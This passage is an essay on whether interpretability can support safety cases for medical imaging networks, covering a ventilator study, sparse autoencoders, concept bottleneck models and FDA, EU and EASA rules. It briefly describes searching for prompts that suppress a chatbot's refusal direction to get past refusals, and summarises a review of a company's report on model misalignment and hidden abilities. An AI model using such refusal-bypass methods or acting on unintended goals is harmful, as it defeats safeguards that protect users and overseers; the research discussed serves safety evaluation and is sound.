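Li and colleagues could tell that hierarchical heads helped predict behaviour on unfamiliar strings because they had 270 networks and knew how each behaved on such strings. A hospital has only one network. Its manufacturer could train more copies, and the ten retinal networks that differed only by seed show that medical copies can differ in ways worth predicting. But ten would be far too few to establish a relationship as weak as the one in the question-forming networks. Copies that share a fixed foundation model and differ only in the last layer take little compute to train, but most of their internals are identical, so there is little to compare.

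Researchers also lack a short list of rules that a chest X-ray network might have learned. In the bracket experiment there were only two candidate rules, and the researchers had designed the data around them. The COVID-19 networks appeared to have many interchangeable shortcuts, and an inspector would have to think of each one before looking for it. Huang and colleagues needed an outline of how the model solves each task. Diagnosis is more like answering exam questions on many subjects than picking out a name, and for those exam questions they had only the multiple-choice format to work with. On familiar exam questions, their method did slightly worse than the model's own confidence (0.79 against 0.81).

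Forecasting behaviour from internals is probably harder in larger networks. The bracket networks had at most 12 attention heads, while a ViT-Base/16 has 144, and Li and colleagues expect single heads to matter less in larger networks. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) list poor performance under distribution shift as the main limitation of methods that study internal mechanisms. They add that a sparse autoencoder may not contain the concept an investigator wants to examine.

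Forecasts from a network's internals are also hard to check in the cases where they are most useful. If a hospital has labelled scans from the new setting, it can run the network on them and measure how well it does. A forecast is most useful when no such scans exist, as with a scanner or an implant that is not yet in use. The example of "@@" suggests a way to check a forecast in these cases. If the parts of a network that respond to the edge of the heart also responded to pacemaker wires, a tester could add the wires of a new pacemaker to ordinary X-rays and see whether the diagnosis changed. The edited X-rays would have to be realistic enough, and free enough of other changes, for the tester to be sure that the wires were responsible.

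## Whether safety assurance should rest on internal explanations

Forecasts from a network's internals are still rare and hard to check, but hospitals and regulators have to decide about deployment with whatever evidence exists. In many safety-critical industries, developers present that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that a network is safe for flagging pneumonia on adult chest X-rays at one hospital. The developers divide this into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Reviewers can look for a claim with poor evidence, or ask whether the smaller claims could all be true and the main one false. For example, a network might find 90% of pneumonia cases on held-out scans and run without software errors, but still be dangerous for patients imaged on portable machines.

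### A safety case for a ventilator network

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) presents part of a safety case for a convolutional network that predicts when an intensive care patient can come off a ventilator. Staff may have to put the breathing tube back urgently if they remove it too early, while waiting too long puts the patient at risk of complications such as pneumonia. The network reads 25 details from the patient's records instead of an image, but a safety case for a network that reads scans could have the same structure.

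| Claim | Evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A black box is worth using here | AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression | Test result |
| The training data suit the task | Training cases with the most influence on one prediction | Explanation |
| The network relies on medically sensible details | Average importance of each detail | Explanation |
| Small changes do not reverse the prediction | Changes that reversed it for one patient | Explanation |

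The evidence about training data is thin. The team trained one copy of the network with patients whose tube had to be put back within 48 hours, and another copy without them. They chose a patient for whom the copies disagreed and the first copy was wrong. Three of the 15 training cases that contributed most to the mistake were patients whose tube had been put back, so the team left such patients out. But this was a single prediction, and three in 15 means little unless we know how common these patients were in the training data.

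The researchers ranked the details by importance using DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference patient. Sedation came first, followed by the share of oxygen in the air supplied and the type of ventilation. Age, sex and ethnicity had almost no influence. Clinicians found this ranking sensible, but it is an average over all patients, so a detail near the bottom could still matter a great deal for a few of them. The ranking also depends on the reference patient, to whom the team gave the lowest recorded value of every detail, a combination no real patient has.

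For the last claim, the team searched for altered versions of one patient's record that would change the prediction from "keep on the ventilator" to "ready". They found three, each with at least five changes, and took this as a sign of robustness for that patient. The search doesn't rule out that fewer changes would have been enough, and Jia and colleagues say that one patient can't establish robustness in general.

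The network may also be partly predicting what the staff are about to do, a possible problem that Jia and colleagues do not discuss. In all three altered records, the patient had passed a breathing trial, a test that staff run when they are already considering removing the tube. Staff had also changed the ventilator's mode and lowered one of its pressure settings. A passed breathing trial is evidence that a patient is ready, so relying on it is not clearly a fault. However, at a hospital where staff run these trials earlier or less often, the predictions could come at the wrong time. Although the explanation is poor evidence for the claim it was meant to support, it suggests a useful test. Testers could delete the trial results from the records and measure how the outputs change.

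Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves. They don't consider their evidence sufficient for deployment, and say that clinical trials will often be needed too.

### Explanations during use and after an accident

A safety case may also claim that doctors will catch the network's mistakes, and developers may offer saliency maps or other explanations to support this claim. The developers would then need to show that doctors catch more mistakes with the explanations than without them. In the experiment with deliberately biased models, saliency maps gave clinicians little protection from the models' errors.

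Jia and colleagues suggest that altered records could help a clinician see what is preventing the removal of a patient's tube. But the records show what would change the network's output, which may not be what would help the patient. For example, switching the ventilator to another mode might make the network predict "ready" without making the patient any better able to breathe.

An explanation needs to reveal less after an accident, because investigators already know that the network failed and which scan it failed on. If a network missed a collapsed lung, they can run the same version on the same scan, edit one thing at a time, and see which edit corrects the output. They can't do this with a doctor, who may not remember why they misread a scan. An explanation could help investigators choose what to edit first, and a wrong one would only slow them down. They can run these tests only if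 the hospital has kept the scan and the exact version of the software. The tests also come too late for that patient, though they could protect others.

### Looking for faults that no test set contains

The main argument for relying on internal explanations is that tests can cover only some of the cases a network will meet. Sharkey and colleagues say that a finite set of tests cannot fully capture behaviour that appears only in unforeseen circumstances, and that accurate prediction in new settings is "arguably impossible" without understanding the network's internals. The second claim is too strong for average performance, which researchers have sometimes forecast well from outputs alone, but it is more plausible for rare failures.

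If a network makes no serious mistakes on *n* randomly chosen scans, testers can be 95% confident only that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/*n*. This is because a network with a true rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of making no serious mistakes on *n* scans, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 labelled scans without a serious mistake, and the result would apply only to scans like those tested. Knowledge of the network's internals might help people foresee failures on other scans.

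Researchers at Anthropic expressed a similar hope in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), for which they used sparse autoencoders to extract up to 34 million features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They write that interpretability could become a "test set for safety" that shows whether a model that appears safe in training will be safe in deployment. They add that such an analysis would give confidence only if it still held on data unlike the data used to produce it.

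Templeton and colleagues report two encouraging signs. They trained the autoencoders only on text, but a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge. Some features responded both to general discussion of a problem and to examples of it, such as security flaws in code. They rightly warn against inferring much from this, because the "living rooms" feature in another model failed on French text.

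A more basic difficulty is that finding a fault is much easier than showing that there are none. An inspector needs only one correctly described feature to discover that a network relies on chest drains, even if the rest of the network is unexplained. A safety case must show that the network contains no mechanism that would cause serious harm, which requires a nearly complete inventory of its mechanisms. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a strong version of that claim would require substantial progress in both dividing networks into parts and describing what the parts do. The autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in one layer's activations. That leaves up to 35% in which a fault could go unseen, even if every description were correct.

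Mathematical proofs about a network would remove the need to trust descriptions of how it works. Sharkey and colleagues mention researchers who proved limits on the accuracy of a single-layer transformer on an artificial task, with great difficulty. Networks that read scans pose a further obstacle, because nobody can define in terms of pixels what it means for an X-ray to show pneumonia. One could prove that slightly changing a few pixels never changes the output, but the network could still rely on a portable X-ray machine's marker. For now, inspecting a network can give a hospital good reason to reject it but very little reason to accept it.

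### Tested reliability without a known mechanism

Others argue that medicine has never needed to know why something works. The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and that scientists are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Careful testing justifies such treatments. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) make the same comparison, using paracetamol as the example, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They consider today's explanations too unreliable to justify individual decisions and recommend thorough validation instead.

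In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that evidence of a reliable process could justify trust in a system that nobody can see into. Such evidence includes software checks, robustness tests, a record of past successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts who built the system or work with it. Durán and Jongsma add that a reliable output does not by itself settle what a doctor ought to do.

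Medicine also offers reasons to distrust a convincing mechanism. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but a randomised trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. A saliency map that highlights the lungs can be just as misleading. Ghassemi's paper makes a related point, that explanation methods describe what a model did without showing whether it was right to do it. Jia and colleagues accept this, but reply that clinicians can supply the missing judgement.

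The MASAI mammography trial is probably the best support for this position. Whether the position also holds for hospitals outside the trial depends on how similar networks are to drugs.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A trained network, like a drug, does not change between the trial and later use. Every tablet contains the same molecule, and a network's weights stay the same until the company updates them. The larger differences are in what each acts on.

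| | Drug | Network that reads scans |
|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | Human bodies | Image files made by scanners and staff |
| How quickly that changes | Over generations | Overnight, if a hospital changes a scanner or its settings |
| Known reasons for different results | Age, weight, kidney and liver function, some genes, other drugs | Disease and patient mix, plus image differences that people may not notice |
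| How failure appears | Often as symptoms | Often not at all, until a later diagnosis |
| Testing the same case with and without a change | Difficult, because a first treatment can affect the next | Easy, on any stored scan |

Pharmacologists have reason to expect a drug tested in Sweden to work in Spain, because people in both countries have the same organs and much the same chemistry, and they know many of the differences that matter. There is no comparable reason to expect a network that works on one scanner to work on another. Even ordinary chest X-rays from two hospitals differed enough for a network to identify almost perfectly which hospital each came from.

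Suppose a trial measures a network's sensitivity on two types of scanner, *A* and *B*, and finds 90% and 84%. If *q* is the share of diseased patients whom a new hospital scans on each type, its expected sensitivity is

90% × *q*_A + 84% × *q*_B

as long as the patients are otherwise similar. With half on each, this gives 87%. If the hospital uses scanner *C*, the formula needs a number that the trial did not provide. Someone could assume that *C* is similar to *A* or *B*, but the trial gives no reason to believe it. Drug trials have the same gap when they leave out, say, people with kidney failure, but doctors usually know enough about the body to recognise that this group needs caution.

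Lithium shows how useful such partial knowledge can be. Doctors don't know exactly how it steadies a patient's mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the blood. They can therefore predict that a common type of diuretic, which makes the kidneys remove less of it, could raise lithium to a poisonous level. They can check the level with a blood test. US rules normally require a drug's label to describe how the drug works, but they let the manufacturer state that this is unknown.

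Calling lithium a black box makes the comparison too favourable to untested networks, because doctors understand the part of its behaviour that lets them foresee many of its dangers. The nearest equivalent for a network that reads scans would be knowing what it relies on, meaning which changes in the image alter its output. This requires much less than a full account of the mechanism, and testers can learn much of it by editing images, without looking inside the network.

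The comparison with drugs answers some of the objections to relying on tested reliability. Drug trials also miss rare side effects and often exclude frail patients, and regulators respond by monitoring drugs after approval, not by requiring an explanation of how they work. Networks are also easier to test than drugs in some respects. Testers can run a network on a million stored scans without harming anyone, and can compare its outputs for the same scan with and without a pacemaker. If a hospital buys scanner *C*, it could scan some willing patients on both the old and new machines and compare the outputs, provided this doesn't expose them to much extra radiation. So a network could have far better evidence of reliability than most drugs. But the comparison doesn't justify deploying a network on every scanner after one successful trial.

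### Models that people can read

Rudin would avoid the dispute by using models that people can understand from the start. She objects to explaining a black box afterwards because a perfectly accurate explanation could replace the black box, so any explanation that can't replace it must be wrong somewhere. Quinn and colleagues make the same argument. The argument shows that such explanations are incomplete, but they can still be true and useful. For example, "The output rises when a chest drain is visible" could be correct without being enough to diagnose anyone. The argument is stronger against explanations that claim to show the whole reason for a particular diagnosis, because a doctor can't tell which part is wrong.

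The ventilator study gives some idea of how much performance can be lost by using a readable model. The convolutional network clearly outperformed logistic regression, a simple weighted sum that people can read. But an ordinary neural network had an AUC of only 0.784, worse than both logistic regression and a decision tree (0.808), so complexity did not always help. All the records came from one Boston hospital, so it is unclear whether the convolutional network's advantage would hold elsewhere.

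This comparison doesn't refute Rudin, who argues that people can find and fix a readable model's faults, which often makes it more accurate in the end. The team tried a few standard methods and did not report a long search for the best readable model. Jia and colleagues agree that a readable model is preferable when it performs about as well.

For images, one popular compromise is the concept bottleneck model. A neural network *g* turns the image *x* into scores *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on for signs that doctors have chosen, such as a cloudy patch. A simple formula then combines the scores:

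*z* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*

The diagnosis can depend on the image only through these scores, and a doctor who disagrees with one can correct it.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2020) tested this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. For grading arthritis on knee X-rays, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network, and replacing two of its scores with radiologists' values reduced its typical error by about a quarter. For identifying bird species, its error rate was between 20% and 24%, depending on the training method, compared with about 17% for an ordinary network. The loss of accuracy therefore varies with the task, and probably with how well the chosen signs capture what matters. Lee and colleagues add that experts' lists of signs don't transfer easily to other tasks, or sometimes even to other datasets. A developer also needs training images labelled for every sign.

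The readable formula also covers only the step after the network *g*, which is still a black box. Suppose a model uses a single sign, a cloudy patch, and the formula *z* = 6.8*c* − 4.5, where *c* is *g*'s score for the patch. If a portable machine's marker makes *g* give a score of 0.7 to an X-ray with no patch, the output is a 56% probability of pneumonia. The formula would not show that the marker caused the score. However, a doctor who saw no patch on the X-ray could set the score to 0, which would lower the output to about 1%.

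The design can therefore help doctors recognise a mistake during use, but it is less useful for predicting one beforehand. Lee and colleagues similarly rate claims from concept bottlenecks as testable but not yet predictive. The design also gives no protection when the software clears scans that no human reads.

The best objection to requiring readable models is that lower accuracy also harms patients. If a readable model missed three more cancers in every hundred, those patients would certainly be harmed, whereas the more accurate model might have no hidden fault. A regulator would have to weigh a measured loss against an unmeasured risk. Where the readable model is equally accurate, as in the knee example, this objection does not apply and Rudin's argument is convincing.

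### Using explanations to choose tests

Explanations can also guide testing without serving as evidence of safety. Testers can treat each one as a guess about how the network will fail, then check it on real or edited images. Sharkey and colleagues say that imperfect methods may help evaluators develop such hypotheses. Lee and colleagues propose looking for weaknesses in a model's internals before release and writing difficult test cases that target them. In their translation example, researchers might notice that the model represents "doctor" and "male" in nearly the same way. They could then test sentences about female doctors even if the training data contained none.

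With this approach, a wrong explanation does little damage. If a saliency map highlights a hospital tag that the network ignores, testers remove the tag, see no change, and move on. The approach has also worked in practice. A language model's attention heads suggested that the symbol "@@" would disrupt its line breaks, and it did. Sharkey and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers found a direction in chatbots' activations that is needed for refusing harmful requests. Others then searched for prompts that reduced activity along that direction, which may uncover prompts that get past the refusals faster than an unguided search.

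The difficulty comes when the testers find nothing. Suppose a share *r* of networks have a serious fault, and this combination of inspection and testing finds a share *d* of those faults. False alarms don't matter here because the tests rule them out. The chance that a network still has a fault after a clean result is

*r*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *rd*)

If one network in five has a serious fault and the method finds 60% of these faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to 9%. If the method finds only 25%, the chance falls to 16%, which is hardly worth putting in a safety case. If it finds 95%, the chance falls to about 1%.

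Nobody knows the value of *d* for medical networks. Developers could estimate it by having another team plant faults in copies of the network and counting how many the inspectors find. The estimate would probably be too high, because planted faults tend to be simpler than natural ones. Still, a report of no faults would be much stronger evidence from inspectors who had found 18 of 20 planted faults than from inspectors who had never been tested.

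It is also unclear how much explanations add. Zech and colleagues discovered the reversed black and white in Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays by looking at the images, and knowledge of how the images were collected led to the COVID-19 investigation. A fair comparison would give two teams the same network and the same amount of time, but let only one use explanations. If both found the same faults, the time used for explanations would be better spent on more tests.

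### A risk report from a language model company

Companies that build language models have begun to publish arguments similar to safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on misalignment, meaning that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. The section's argument has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely.

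METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and it relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

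A hospital could similarly judge a pneumonia network safe to use if a radiologist read every X-ray anyway, mainly because the network's mistakes could do limited harm. That judgement would provide little evidence about the network itself, and the hospital could not rely on it once the network was clearing X-rays alone. The reason METR gave will likewise weaken as language models become more capable.

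### What regulators ask for in late 2026

The FDA does not require companies to explain how a trained network turns a scan into an output. In draft guidance issued in January 2025, it asks for a description of the model's design and training data, and for test results, including performance in subgroups. The design description covers what the developers chose, such as the number of layers, not what the network learned. Jia and colleagues report that the FDA treats explainability as one component of transparency. They suggest that explanations could help show that a network's outputs have a sound medical basis, but a company can also support this with clinical evidence.

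Since 2022, US law has also allowed companies to get advance approval for planned changes to a device. The company's plan describes each change, how the company will make and test it, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For example, it could retrain a network for a new scanner and release the new version if it passed the agreed tests. But the retrained network could pass a test of average accuracy while relying on a different shortcut from the old one, so a good plan would also repeat any tests with edited images and compare results across subgroups.

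The European Union's AI Act requires more explicit information, but not yet for medical devices. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. For devices already on the market by August 2028, the duties will apply only if the design changes significantly, although a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A scan-reading system that a private clinic buys in 2027 could therefore remain exempt from the duties for years. European medical device law, which requires clinical evidence, applies in the meantime.

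When the duties begin, Article 13 of the Act will require developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Article 14 will require human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and override it. A company could probably meet both articles with good instructions, thorough test results and a well-designed display, without knowing what the network's internal features represent. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them. The right covers listed uses, including emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general.

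Aviation regulators come closer to asking about internals. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. The guidance distinguishes the explanations that pilots and other users need during operation from those that engineers and accident investigators need. Applicants should identify who needs an explanation and document the methods that provide it. EASA does not require a complete account of the mechanism, however. It accepts that developers may be unable to explain a model's inner workings fully enough, and asks for further safeguards against the remaining risk.

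| | What developers must or should provide | Is a full account of the learned mechanism required? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Test results, a description of the design and data, and a plan for any pre-approved changes | No |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices from August 2028 | Information for interpreting outputs, known limitations, and means of human oversight | No |
| EASA guidance | Explanations suited to users, engineers and investigators, with safeguards where these fall short | No |

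EASA also asks developers to define the conditions a system is meant to work in and to monitor whether it stays within them. Hospitals could adopt this rule without any advance in interpretability. They could list the scanners, settings and kinds of patient that the tests covered, and have the software send any other scan to a doctor without scoring it. The list would protect patients only from differences that someone had thought to record. Each rejected scan would also make more work for staff, as nurses in Thailand found when the retinopathy system rejected their photographs.
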